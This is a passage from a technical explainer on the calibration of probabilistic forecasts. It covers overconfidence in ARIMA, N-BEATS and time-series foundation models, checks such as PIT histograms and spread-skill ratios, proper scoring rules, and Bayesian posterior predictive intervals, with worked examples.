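ARIMA and N-BEATS were underconfident on the five datasets other than patents, contrary to the usual pattern. ARIMA's centred error was between −0.26 and −0.41 on those datasets, so intervals with an average stated coverage of 50% contained 76% to 91% of outcomes. N-BEATS's centred error ranged from −0.04 to −0.24.

The ARIMA result is doubtful, however. As a control, Adler and colleagues generated independent noise, which ARIMA should handle almost perfectly. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, which accounts for its centred error of −0.24. Estimation error cannot explain this, since even 64 observations determine a standard deviation to within about 9%. The extra width probably came from the way the study converted ARIMA's output into quantiles. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026)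 tested automatic ARIMA from the same software library on series simulated from nine known processes and found it slightly overconfident. Its 80% intervals covered 76% of outcomes over the first 12 steps and 72% over steps 25 to 48.

The N-BEATS result is more credible but less uniform. N-BEATS was overconfident on patents and on both synthetic series (pure noise and an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.9). Adler and colleagues trained it on a single series in each synthetic test, so overfitting is the likely cause.

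When Adler and colleagues extended the forecasts to 256 steps, using the four datasets with long enough records, the three foundation models that needed rollouts (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0) became overconfident. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the centred error was often above 0.15, so intervals with an average stated coverage of 50% held less than 35% of outcomes. Sampling 100 paths generally gave better calibration than branching, and longer blocks improved both, which suggests that compounding errors did more harm than wrongly treating the steps within a block as independent. TiRex and YingLong can forecast 256 steps without a rollout, and they showed no significant bias. TimesFM-3, a newer model, also covers its horizon in a single pass. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, the coverage of its 80% intervals fell only from 79% to 76%.

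Adler and colleagues describe feeding back the median but report results only for branching and sampling. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested it with a foundation model that forecasts 1,024 steps per pass. They extended its forecasts to 3,072 steps on 138 series and scored them by the CRPS, which measures the error of a whole predictive distribution. Feeding back one path per quantile beat feeding back the median by 4.8% on average, and forecasting all 3,072 steps in one pass did about as well as the quantile paths. These differences are small, perhaps because the spread restarted only twice, compared with 15 times in a 256-step forecast made in blocks of 16. The CRPS also depends on accuracy, so it does not isolate how much spread the median rollout lost. Access to recent data mattered far more, since all three methods scored 2.5 to 2.6 times worse over the rolled-out steps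 than the same model did when given the true values up to the previous 32-step block.

A calibration measure that pools all steps can miss this problem, because intervals that are too narrow just after each restart may offset intervals that are too wide elsewhere. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* compared the pooled measure that Adler and colleagues used with one that scores each step separately, and the step-by-step errors were 40% higher on average. The error at the worst step also rose with forecast length, from 0.13 at about 50 steps to 0.30 at about 740. These errors have no sign, so they show that calibration gets worse but not that every model becomes overconfident.

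Models that sample whole paths can also have too little spread. In the same evaluation, Sundial, a foundation model that samples whole trajectories, had 80% intervals that covered only 40% of outcomes, even on short forecasts. If its errors were Gaussian, its spread was about two fifths of the right size. Drawing 500 samples instead of 100 made almost no difference, so the intervals were narrow because of the distribution the network had learned.

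## How do scoring rules and calibration checks reveal too little spread?

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's spread, since even a correct 95% interval misses one outcome in twenty on average. Every check therefore compares many forecasts with their outcomes. Suppose each outcome is drawn from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecaster always issues N(0, s²). The forecast mean is then correct, but the standard deviation is s times the correct value, so s = 0.5 means the forecast has half the correct spread.

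### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall inside the forecast's intervals at several stated levels. On a plot of actual against stated coverage, an overconfident forecast lies below the diagonal. Checking several levels matters because a distribution of the wrong shape can have the right coverage at 95% but not at 50%.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, covers all levels at once. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome, p = F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of the PIT values is flat. In the example, the share of PIT values below u is

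Φ(s Φ⁻¹(u))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, the lowest and highest tenths of the histogram each hold 26% of the outcomes and the two middle tenths hold 5% each. This U shape is the usual sign of overconfidence. Forecasts that are too wide give a hump, and biased forecasts give a slope.

The equivalent for an ensemble is the rank histogram, which records where the outcome falls among the sorted members. With n members there are n + 1 possible positions, all equally likely if the outcome behaves like another member. The outcome should therefore fall outside the range of a ten-member ensemble in 2 cases out of 11, or 18% of the time. If the members have half the right spread, this happens about 46% of the time.

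Another check divides each forecast error by the forecast's standard deviation. These standardised errors should have variance 1, and in the example they have variance 1/s². Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, explain that for a Gaussian forecast the standardised error equals Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the PIT value. They build on Berkowitz's test of whether these values have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation from one period to the next.

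| Check | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% interval | 26% | 50% | 82% |
| Coverage of 80% interval | 48% | 80% | 99% |
| Coverage of 95% interval | 67% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Variance of standardised errors | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Spread-skill ratio, large ensemble | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

### The spread-skill ratio and its correction

Weather forecasters mostly use the spread-skill ratio in the last row, which is an ensemble's spread (the square root of the average variance of the members) divided by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. A small ensemble scores below 1 even when it is perfect. If the outcome and the n members are independent draws from the same distribution with variance σ², the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is σ² + σ²/n, as in the example of the shop that forecasts with its average sales. The uncorrected ratio of a perfect ensemble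 is therefore about √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.82 with two members, 0.91 with five and 0.99 with fifty.

The usual correction multiplies the ratio by √((n + 1)/n), as in *Lost in Latent Space* (2025). This assumes that the member variance is calculated with a divisor of n − 1. With a divisor of n, the factor becomes √((n + 1)/(n − 1)), as in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026). *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) instead subtracts the average member variance divided by n from the squared error before taking the ratio. Both approaches give 1 for a perfect ensemble but differ for an imperfect one. For a two-member ensemble with half the right spread, multiplying gives 0.58 and subtracting gives 0.5, so published ratios from small ensembles are not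 always comparable.

A ratio below 1 does not always mean that the spread is too small, because bias also enlarges the error. For example, a correct spread of 1 and a constant bias of 0.75 give an error of 1.25 and a ratio of 0.8. Widening the ensemble would raise the ratio, but removing the bias would be better. Measurement error in the observations also lowers the ratio. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, describe the standard remedy of subtracting the variance of the measurement error from the squared error.

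### How a poor forecast can pass

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated four forecasters who all produce nearly flat PIT histograms. Each day, the outcome comes from N(μ, 1), with μ drawn afresh from N(0, 1). The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1). The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues N(0, 2), where 2 is the variance. The "unfocused" forecaster issues an equal mixture of the right distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The last forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, picks one of three students at random to make the forecast. One student's forecast is half a unit too high, another's is half a unit too low, and the third's has the right mean but a variance of 1.69.

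The 90% intervals of all four forecasters covered between 89.5% and 90.7% of 10,000 outcomes. Two of Hamill's three students were overconfident, with a spread of 1 and a typical error of 1.12, but the histogram didn't show this because the third student's spread was too large.

The forecasters did differ in sharpness, with 90% intervals that averaged 3.29 wide for the ideal forecaster, 3.62 for Hamill's, 3.68 for the unfocused and 4.65 for the climatological. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Either goal alone is easy to reach, since anyone can issue narrow intervals, and the climatological forecaster is calibrated without using any information about the particular day.

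Coverage and width can mislead even together if someone checks them only on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose true spread changes from step to step. They compared the correct 95% interval with one designed to be as narrow as possible on average while keeping 95% coverage. Both covered 95% of outcomes, but the second had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for the correct interval. It was narrower because it shrank to a single point when the true spread was largest, which made it most overconfident at those steps.

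Ensembles have a related problem. Dirkson and Buehner show that an ensemble's spread can match its error even when its members vary too much or too little from one occasion to the next. Suppose outcomes have variance 1 across occasions and the members of a large ensemble have variance 1.44. If the members correlate at 0.653 with each other and 0.6 with the outcome, the average ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean are both 0.50, so the spread-skill ratio is 1. Yet when the ensemble mean is one unit above normal, the outcome is on average only 0.77 above normal. If the members instead vary too little, the outcome lies consistently among the most extreme members on unusual days. The rank histogram is also flat in such cases if the members and outcomes are Gaussian. Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning the spread to satisfy these checks can make forecasts worse, and propose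 measuring the errors in mean, variance and correlation separately.

A stricter check groups forecasts by their spread and tests whether errors are larger in the groups with more spread. Plotting squared error against ensemble variance should give a slope of 1. However, small ensembles estimate their variance poorly, and some of the largest estimates are large by chance, which flattens the slope even for a perfect ensemble. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examined forecasts a few weeks ahead from the European weather centre ECMWF and found slopes significantly different from those expected from ensemble size alone in only about 15% of the area.

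### Scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on its distribution and the outcome, so it can rank forecasters who all pass the calibration checks. Lower scores are better in the versions used here. A rule is proper if no forecaster can improve their expected score by reporting something other than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

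Improper rules can reward too little spread. One plausible rule scores a distribution by its density at the outcome, with higher being better. In the N(0, s²) example the expected density is 1/√(2π(1 + s²)), which is largest at s = 0, so a forecaster scores best by claiming certainty. Another adds the squared error of the mean to the forecast variance, and it also gives its best score at zero variance.

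Three proper rules are in common use. The log score is the negative logarithm of the density f that the forecast gave to the outcome y:

−log f(y)

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. On the right, the first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. It also works directly on ensemble members, which have no density.

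The interval score applies to a central interval from l to u with stated coverage 1 − α:

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so an outcome one unit outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 units of extra width. In the simulation with the shrinking interval, the correct interval had the best (lowest) score, 9.55 against 10.64.

### What half the right spread costs under each rule

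In the example, the average of y² is 1, so the expected log score is log s + ½ log(2π) + 1/(2s²). Subtracting its value at s = 1 gives the loss from a wrong spread:

log s + 1/(2s²) − ½

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast, which Mitchell and Hall use to unify several calibration tests. It is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. At s = 0.5 the loss is 0.81 nats, so the forecast typically gave the outcome less than half the density that the true distribution did. At s = 2 the loss is 0.32 nats.

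For the CRPS, X − y is Gaussian with variance 1 + s² and X − X′ is Gaussian with variance 2s². The average absolute value of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ is τ√(2/π). The expected CRPS is therefore

(√(2(1 + s²)) − s) / √π

which is 1/√π, or 0.56, at s = 1. The loss relative to that value is √(2(1 + s²)) − s − 1. It is 8% at s = 0.5 and 16% at s = 2.

The table gives the losses for several spreads. The interval scores follow from the same kind of calculation.

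| s | Log score (nats) | CRPS | 50% interval score | 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.11 | 21% | 14% | 265% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 8% | 6% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 0.04 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 16% | 19% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 83% | 113% | 235% |

The CRPS penalises a halved spread half as much as a doubled one, whereas the log score penalises the halved spread more. As the forecast spread s falls to zero, the CRPS loss never exceeds 41%, while the log score's loss grows without limit. For spreads within about 20% of the truth, both rules penalise too little and too much spread almost equally, and the losses are small.

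The CRPS is lenient on overconfidence because it gives little weight to the tails, where overconfidence does most of its harm. It equals the average of α/2 times the interval score over all values of α from 0 to 1. The score for the 95% interval (α = 0.05) therefore gets a tenth of the weight of the score for the 50% interval (α = 0.5).

For this reason, a model with slightly better point forecasts can win a comparison by CRPS even when its spread is too narrow. Suppose one forecaster has errors with a standard deviation of 1 and reports a spread of 1, while another has errors of 0.9 and reports 0.45. The second has a CRPS almost 3% better, although only 67% of outcomes fall inside its 95% intervals. Its log score is 0.70 nats worse.

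Gneiting and Raftery's weather data show the same effect. A five-member ensemble made 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each 48 hours ahead. Its spread was 2.13 millibars and its error was 3.30 millibars. Gneiting and Raftery built a Gaussian forecast around each ensemble mean and multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r. The CRPS was best at r = 1.62 and the log score at r = 2.41. The 90% intervals reached 90% coverage at r = 2.11, so tuning the spread by CRPS would have left them too narrow. The improper density score was best at r = 0.05.

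The ensemble needed inflation partly because it was small. Even a perfect ensemble of five Gaussian members would need r of about 1.42 for 90% coverage, because five values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

A few forecasts with very small spread can strongly affect the log score. For a Gaussian forecast, the r² that gives the best log score is the average squared standardised error, so that average was about 5.8 in the pressure data. The members of some ensembles almost agreed, and dividing even a modest error by a tiny spread gives a huge standardised error. Gneiting and Raftery consider the log score too sensitive to such cases and prefer the CRPS. According to *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019), this sensitivity can also favour models with larger variances even when they are worse at most locations. However, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring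 Rules* (2011) describes the log score as good at exposing overconfident forecasts.

Someone worried about overconfidence should probably report the CRPS together with coverage or the 95% interval score. The log score is also useful when the forecast has a density and the average score is not dominated by a few forecasts whose spread has collapsed.

### Checking one horizon at a time

Errors in spread at different horizons can cancel. For example, a model's spread might be 1.28 times the right size one day ahead and 0.81 times the right size ten days ahead, with equal numbers of forecasts at each.

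| Stated coverage | One day ahead | Ten days ahead | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 42% | 51% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% | 89% | 94% |

Neither horizon is calibrated, even though the pooled column looks almost perfect. A user planning ten days ahead would see outcomes fall outside the 95% interval more than twice as often as the expected 5%.

For each quantile, a pooled measure averages coverage over horizons and then takes the absolute error, so positive and negative errors can cancel. A horizon-by-horizon measure takes the absolute error at each horizon and then averages, so it can never be smaller than the pooled measure. Part of the 40% average increase from the pooled to the horizon-by-horizon measure in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* is due to chance, since absolute errors do not average to zero even for a perfect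 forecast. With ten independent outcomes, the share falling below a perfect median forecast differs from 50% by 12 percentage points on average.

Scores also need to be separated by forecast horizon. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that targets with large values dominate an average CRPS. For a random walk, the CRPS of a correct forecast grows with the square root of the horizon, so step 20 counts about 4.5 times as much as step 1 in a simple average. A model whose spread is much too narrow at the first few steps would have only a slightly worse average score.

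Errors can also cancel over time. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, note that a PIT histogram can be flat when a period of forecasts that are too low is followed by one of forecasts that are too high. Their test accumulates evidence month by month, like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the forecasts being calibrated. If one-step forecasts are calibrated, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. The test can therefore run continuously, and a sharp rise in the gambler's money shows when calibration failed.

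### Few independent outcomes at far horizons

The standard error of a coverage estimate from m independent outcomes is √(c(1 − c)/m), where c is the true coverage.

| True coverage | 10 independent windows | 100 independent windows |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 12.6 points | 4.0 points |

At a far horizon, even a long record contains few independent forecast windows. Two forecasts for twelve months ahead, issued one month apart, share eleven months of noise, so if one misses, the other probably misses too. Gneiting and colleagues note that even ideal k-step forecasts can have PIT values that are correlated up to k − 1 steps apart. A test that treats these values as independent will therefore reject good forecasts too often.

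Overlapping windows still add some information. For a random walk with known drift, the errors of two h-step forecasts issued k steps apart have correlation 1 − k/h, and their squared errors have the square of that correlation. Summing the correlations between squared errors shows that using all the overlapping windows estimates the error variance about as well as having 1.5 times as many non-overlapping windows as the record contains.

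Grob and colleagues' test period for euro-area inflation runs from late 2010 to April 2025. It gives 175 monthly forecasts but only about 14 separate twelve-month windows. Because the twelve-month forecasts overlap, the researchers split them into twelve interleaved series, each with one forecast per year, and average the evidence across the series. The rejection threshold must then rise by a factor of e × log 12, or about 6.8. Their test for ensemble forecasts also sets aside the first ten outcomes of each series as a warm-up, which leaves only three or four outcomes per series.

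With only ten forecasts, a calibration check can miss intervals that are too narrow. For example, the 95% interval from a random walk with an estimated drift covers only about 83% of outcomes when the record and the horizon are both 50 months. Ten separate windows of 50 months would take almost 42 years to collect. Even then, at most one of the ten outcomes would fall outside the interval about half of the time, which looks good for a 95% interval. A test of whether the standardised errors have variance 1 is more likely to detect the problem because it uses the size of each error, but it would still fail to detect it in almost half of cases at the usual 5% significance level.

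Forecasters with many series can get more outcomes without mixing horizons by pooling across series at a fixed horizon. Pooling helps less if the series share shocks. Forecasts for a hundred shops during the same recession will mostly miss in the same direction, so the hundred outcomes count as only a few independent ones.

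## How does a Bayesian posterior predictive distribution widen the forecast?

Calibration checks need many outcomes, which can take decades to collect at long horizons. A Bayesian forecast includes from the start the parameter uncertainty that point-trained models leave out, by averaging over the parameter values that remain plausible given the data.

The method begins with a prior distribution p(θ), which states how plausible each parameter value is before the data arrive. The likelihood p(data | θ) is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data under each value. Their product, rescaled so that the total probability is 1, is the posterior distribution:

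p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) p(θ)

The posterior predictive distribution of a future value y averages the forecasts from all parameter values, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | data) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The posterior predictive distribution averages the forecasts from different parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. These forecasts have different centres, so the average is usually wider than the plug-in forecast, which uses a single parameter estimate. By the law of total variance, the predictive variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means.

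Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the idea to a 1774 memoir by Laplace, who worked out the case of trials that either succeed or fail. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, k successes in n trials give the next trial a success probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). After five failures in a row, the plug-in forecast gives success a probability of zero, while Laplace's formula gives it one in seven.

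### Simulating the forecast

Most models have no formula for the integral, so forecasters simulate it. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, describe the usual procedure, which for a forecast of h steps is as follows:

1. Draw one parameter value from the posterior.
2. Simulate a future path of h steps with that value, adding fresh random noise at every step.
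3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. At each horizon, sort the simulated values and read off the quantiles. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The first step usually uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that move from one parameter value to another and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If p(y | θ) has a known formula, the program can average that formula over the drawn parameters instead of simulating outcomes. Krüger and colleagues recommend this because simulation adds avoidable randomness.

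The simulation goes wrong if it leaves out either parameter uncertainty or noise. Paths with drawn parameters but no noise show only the uncertainty about the average path, much like the five squared-error networks on the song data. Paths with noise but the same fitted parameters in every path reproduce the plug-in forecast. Drawing a new parameter value at every step of a path is a less obvious mistake, because the redrawn errors mostly cancel, whereas a real error in the drift accumulates.

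The table shows the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval under each mistake, for the random walk with unknown drift, a known noise level and n = 50 past changes.

| What the simulation draws | h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 50 | h = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, and one drift per path (correct) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise only | 95% | 93% | 83% | 62% |
| Drift only | 22% | 58% | 83% | 92% |
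| Noise, and a new drift at every step | 95% | 93% | 84% | 62% |

Redrawing the drift at every step gives almost the same result as ignoring uncertainty about the drift. One-step forecasts would not reveal this mistake, because redrawing makes no difference at h = 1.

### The Gaussian case

Consider again the shop that forecasts with its average sales, and suppose it knows the noise level σ but not the true average μ. A flat prior gives every value of μ the same weight. The sum of squares in the likelihood depends on μ only through the term n(x̄ − μ)². As a function of μ, the likelihood is therefore proportional to

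exp(−n(μ − x̄)² / (2σ²))

which is a Gaussian shape centred on x̄ with variance σ²/n. This is the posterior. Next month's sales are μ plus independent noise with variance σ², and the sum of two independent Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, so the posterior predictive distribution is

N(x̄, σ² + σ²/n)

The posterior predictive variance equals the variance of the shop's forecast error. For the random walk, the same steps give a variance of hσ² + h²σ²/n at horizon h, which also equals the variance of the forecast error.

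An informative prior narrows the forecast relative to a flat prior. If the prior for μ is Gaussian with mean m and variance τ², it has the same effect as n₀ = σ²/τ² extra observations that average m. The forecast's centre moves from x̄ towards m, and its variance becomes σ²(1 + 1/(n + n₀)). For the random walk with 50 past changes and a prior equivalent to another 50, the posterior predictive spread at h = 50 is 1.22 times the plug-in spread, compared with 1.41 times under a flat prior. The narrower forecast is an improvement only if the prior information is correct.

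If the shop does not know σ either, a common choice is a prior proportional to 1/σ. Averaging over both parameters turns the Gaussian into a Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom:

(y − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n)) ~ tₙ₋₁

Here s is the sample standard deviation with a divisor of n − 1. The t-distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian because the noise level might be higher than the data suggest. With five months of sales, the 95% interval is x̄ ± 3.04s. A plug-in forecast that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ gives x̄ ± 1.75s, which covers 82% of outcomes. Fisher derived the same t-interval in 1935 without a prior, so the Bayesian and classical intervals agree in this case.

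### What the wider forecast gains

Coverage is only one argument for the posterior predictive distribution. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) describes two results that Aitchison published in 1975. In both, the forecast's loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the log-score loss from the previous section.

Aitchison showed that the posterior predictive distribution has the smallest average loss when the parameters come from the prior and the data come from the model. Under these assumptions, the outcome given the observed data follows the posterior predictive distribution exactly. Because the log score is proper, no other forecast can have a better expected score. The same reasoning applies to the CRPS and every other proper scoring rule.

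His second result needs no average over a prior. For a Gaussian outcome with an unknown mean, the flat-prior forecast has a smaller loss than the plug-in forecast whatever the true mean is. The random walk with drift shows why. The true distribution of the change over h months is N(hμ, hσ²). For a forecast N(hμ̂, V), the loss is

½ [log(V/(hσ²)) + (hσ² + h²(μ̂ − μ)²)/V − 1]

Averaged over the possible past records, (μ̂ − μ)² is σ²/n, so the expected loss is

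½ [log(V/(hσ²)) + hσ²(1 + h/n)/V − 1]

Kuboki (1993), in *Inferential Distributions for Non-Bayesian Predictive Fit*, gives the one-step version of this formula. The plug-in forecast has V = hσ² and an expected loss of h/(2n). The Bayesian forecast has V = hσ²(1 + h/n) and an expected loss of ½ log(1 + h/n), which is always smaller because log(1 + x) is less than x for every positive x. Neither loss depends on the true drift.

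The table gives the losses for n = 50, together with the amount by which the plug-in forecast's CRPS exceeds the Bayesian one's.

| | h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 50 | h = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in loss (nats) | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Bayesian loss (nats) | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Extra CRPS of the plug-in forecast | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

At ten months, the Bayesian forecast typically assigns the outcome only about 1% more density than the point-trained forecast does. At 200 months, it assigns more than three times as much. The CRPS shows a much smaller difference because it penalizes overconfidence only mildly, so a forecasting competition scored only by CRPS could easily miss the benefit at 50 months.

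The Bayesian loss of 0.80 at 200 months comes from not knowing the drift, and widening the forecast cannot remove it. George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, showed that no other method has a smaller worst-case loss than the flat-prior forecast. With a single unknown mean, no other method does at least as well for every true value and better for some. With three or more unknown means, however, a prior that pulls all the estimates towards a chosen point has a smaller loss than the flat prior for every combination of true values. The gain is largest when the true means are close to that point.

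Parameter uncertainty can also matter one step ahead if the record is very short. *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (Halme, Poor and Koivunen, 2026) studies alarms that detect a change in a data stream by comparing each new observation with a forecast built from recent data. Just after a change, only a few observations are relevant. In the paper's simulations, replacing plug-in forecasts with full predictive distributions could improve detection substantially, even for simple Gaussian data.

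### What the method guarantees

If the model is right and the parameters come from the prior, the posterior predictive distribution is calibrated on average over the prior, but not for each parameter value separately. Suppose the prior for μ is N(0, 1) and a forecaster uses one observation x from N(μ, 1) to forecast another. The forecast is N(x/2, 1.5), and its 95% interval covers 97% of outcomes if μ is 0, 89% if μ is 2 and 79% if μ is 3. Coverage averages 95% over the prior because values as extreme as 3 are rare. If such values are common in practice, the prior is wrong and the intervals are too narrow.

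The same condition applies to software checks. A common check simulates parameter values, generates data from each, fits the model to those data and compares the fit with the value that generated them. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) shows that this check works when the parameter values are drawn from the prior. It generally fails when they are drawn from the posterior for the real data, even if the computation is exact, because their distribution then differs from the prior used in the fit.

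In some cases, the intervals have exact coverage for every parameter value. This is true of the shop's forecast with a flat prior, since the error y − x̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n) whatever μ is. *On predictive probability matching priors* (2008) explains that coverage is exact when shifting or rescaling the data leaves the family of models unchanged and the prior suits that symmetry. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, that prior is proportional to 1/σ. *Bayesian prediction regions and density estimation with type-2 censored data* (2024) proves a similar result for models with one unknown scale, including lifetime tests that stop after a set number of failures.

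The choice of prior matters most in small samples. Jeffreys' general rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ² for the Gaussian model. With five observations, the 95% intervals from this prior cover only about 92% of outcomes, though they are still much better than the plug-in intervals. The AR(1) coefficient has no symmetry comparable to the Gaussian model's, so Bayesian intervals for an autoregression generally only approximately achieve their stated coverage at any particular value of the coefficient.

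None of these guarantees holds if the model is wrong. Fushiki (2005) proved in *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models* that, in large samples, a bootstrap forecast then generally has a smaller Kullback-Leibler loss than the Bayesian one. The bootstrap refits the model to many randomly resampled copies of the data and averages the resulting plug-in forecasts. The spread of the refitted parameters reflects the real noise, while the posterior's width depends on the noise the model assumes. The gain is usually small compared with the loss caused by the wrong model. For example, if a Gaussian model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 but the true value is 1.5, Fushiki's formula gives a gain of about 0.016 nats with 50 observations, while the wrong noise level adds 0.22 nats of loss.

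### Is the posterior predictive distribution too wide?

The posterior predictive distribution is wider than the distribution that generates the outcomes because it includes uncertainty about the parameters as well as the noise. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, points out that it can therefore fail a calibration test even when the model is right. In his example, the parameter θ has distribution N(0, 1) and each outcome is θ plus standard Gaussian noise, so the forecast is N(0, 2). If θ is 0.5, only 31% of outcomes fall below the forecast's median instead of 50%, and testing more outcomes does not correct this. Conversely, if the outcomes are independent draws from N(0, 2), the forecast is perfectly calibrated, although no value of θ would produce such data.

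Gopal's arithmetic is right, but the test compares one fixed forecast with endless outcomes that all share the same unknown parameter. The forecaster has to cover the error in the estimate as well as the noise. The table shows this for the random walk with n = 50 and h = 50. Each row gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over many possible futures, for a given error in the estimated drift.

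| Error in the estimated drift | Plug-in interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99% |
| One standard error | 83% | 96% |
| Two standard errors | 48% | 78% |
| Average over all past records | 83% | 95% |

The forecaster does not know the size of the error in the estimated drift, and an interval that is right only for a perfect estimate will be too narrow on average. The Bayesian interval allows for this error, which makes it too wide if the estimate is exactly right.

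If a firm forecasts many products with unrelated drifts, about 95% of the outcomes will fall inside its 95% predictive intervals. Coverage is therefore a fair test of Bayesian forecasts when the parameters vary from case to case, and Krüger and colleagues describe such tests against real outcomes as widely accepted. The test is unfair when all the forecasts depend on one estimate, because they will tend to miss together. This is a problem at long horizons, where many forecasts may rest on one short record.

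For those cases, Gopal recommends a posterior predictive check. The program draws one parameter value, simulates a complete set of outcomes from it and calculates the forecast's calibration error on that set. Repeating this many times gives the range of calibration errors expected under the model, and the forecaster checks whether the real error falls within it. This handles the shared parameter correctly. However, a very vague posterior predicts a wide range of calibration errors and passes easily, so Gopal also compares the widths of the ranges.

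### When there is plenty of data

As the sample size n grows, the posterior concentrates around the fitted value, and the plug-in and Bayesian forecasts become almost the same. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a strong version of this result for likelihoods raised to a power τ, where τ = 1 is ordinary Bayesian inference and a very large τ gives the plug-in forecast. For any fixed range of τ, the difference between the forecasts vanishes as n increases, whether or not the model is right. In their simulations with a Gaussian model, changing τ made little difference even at moderate sample sizes. They conclude that parameter uncertainty usually matters less for prediction than noise and doubt about the model.

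In the shop's forecast, the plug-in interval with known σ falls short of 95% coverage by about 11.5/n percentage points, which is 1.1 points with ten months of data and 0.1 points with a hundred. Tian and colleagues report that this coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a wide class of models.

The plug-in forecast can still be overconfident at long horizons, because the convergence result applies when the horizon stays fixed while the record grows. For the random walk, the shortfall is about 11.5h/n points when the horizon h is much smaller than the record length n, and 12 points when h equals n, however long the record.

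McLatchie and colleagues also warn against using plug-in forecasts by default in small samples. In a model of success-or-failure trials, τ still affected the forecasts in some simulated datasets of 100 trials. Their theorem does not cover Bayesian neural networks either, because the posterior does not concentrate on one setting of the weights.

### Forecasting North Atlantic winters

A posterior predictive distribution might help in seasonal climate forecasting, where records are short. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues studied the North Atlantic Oscillation, the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland, in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2018). Britain's Met Office had produced 24-member ensemble forecasts for the 20 winters from 1992 to 2011, each started in late October or early November.

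Siegert and colleagues assumed, in a six-parameter model, that the observations and the ensemble members share a predictable signal, each with its own noise. To forecast each winter, they fitted the model to the other 19 winters, then combined the posterior with that winter's ensemble to calculate the posterior predictive distribution. For comparison, they made a plug-in forecast by fitting a linear regression of the observed pressure difference on the ensemble mean and using the residual variance as the forecast variance.

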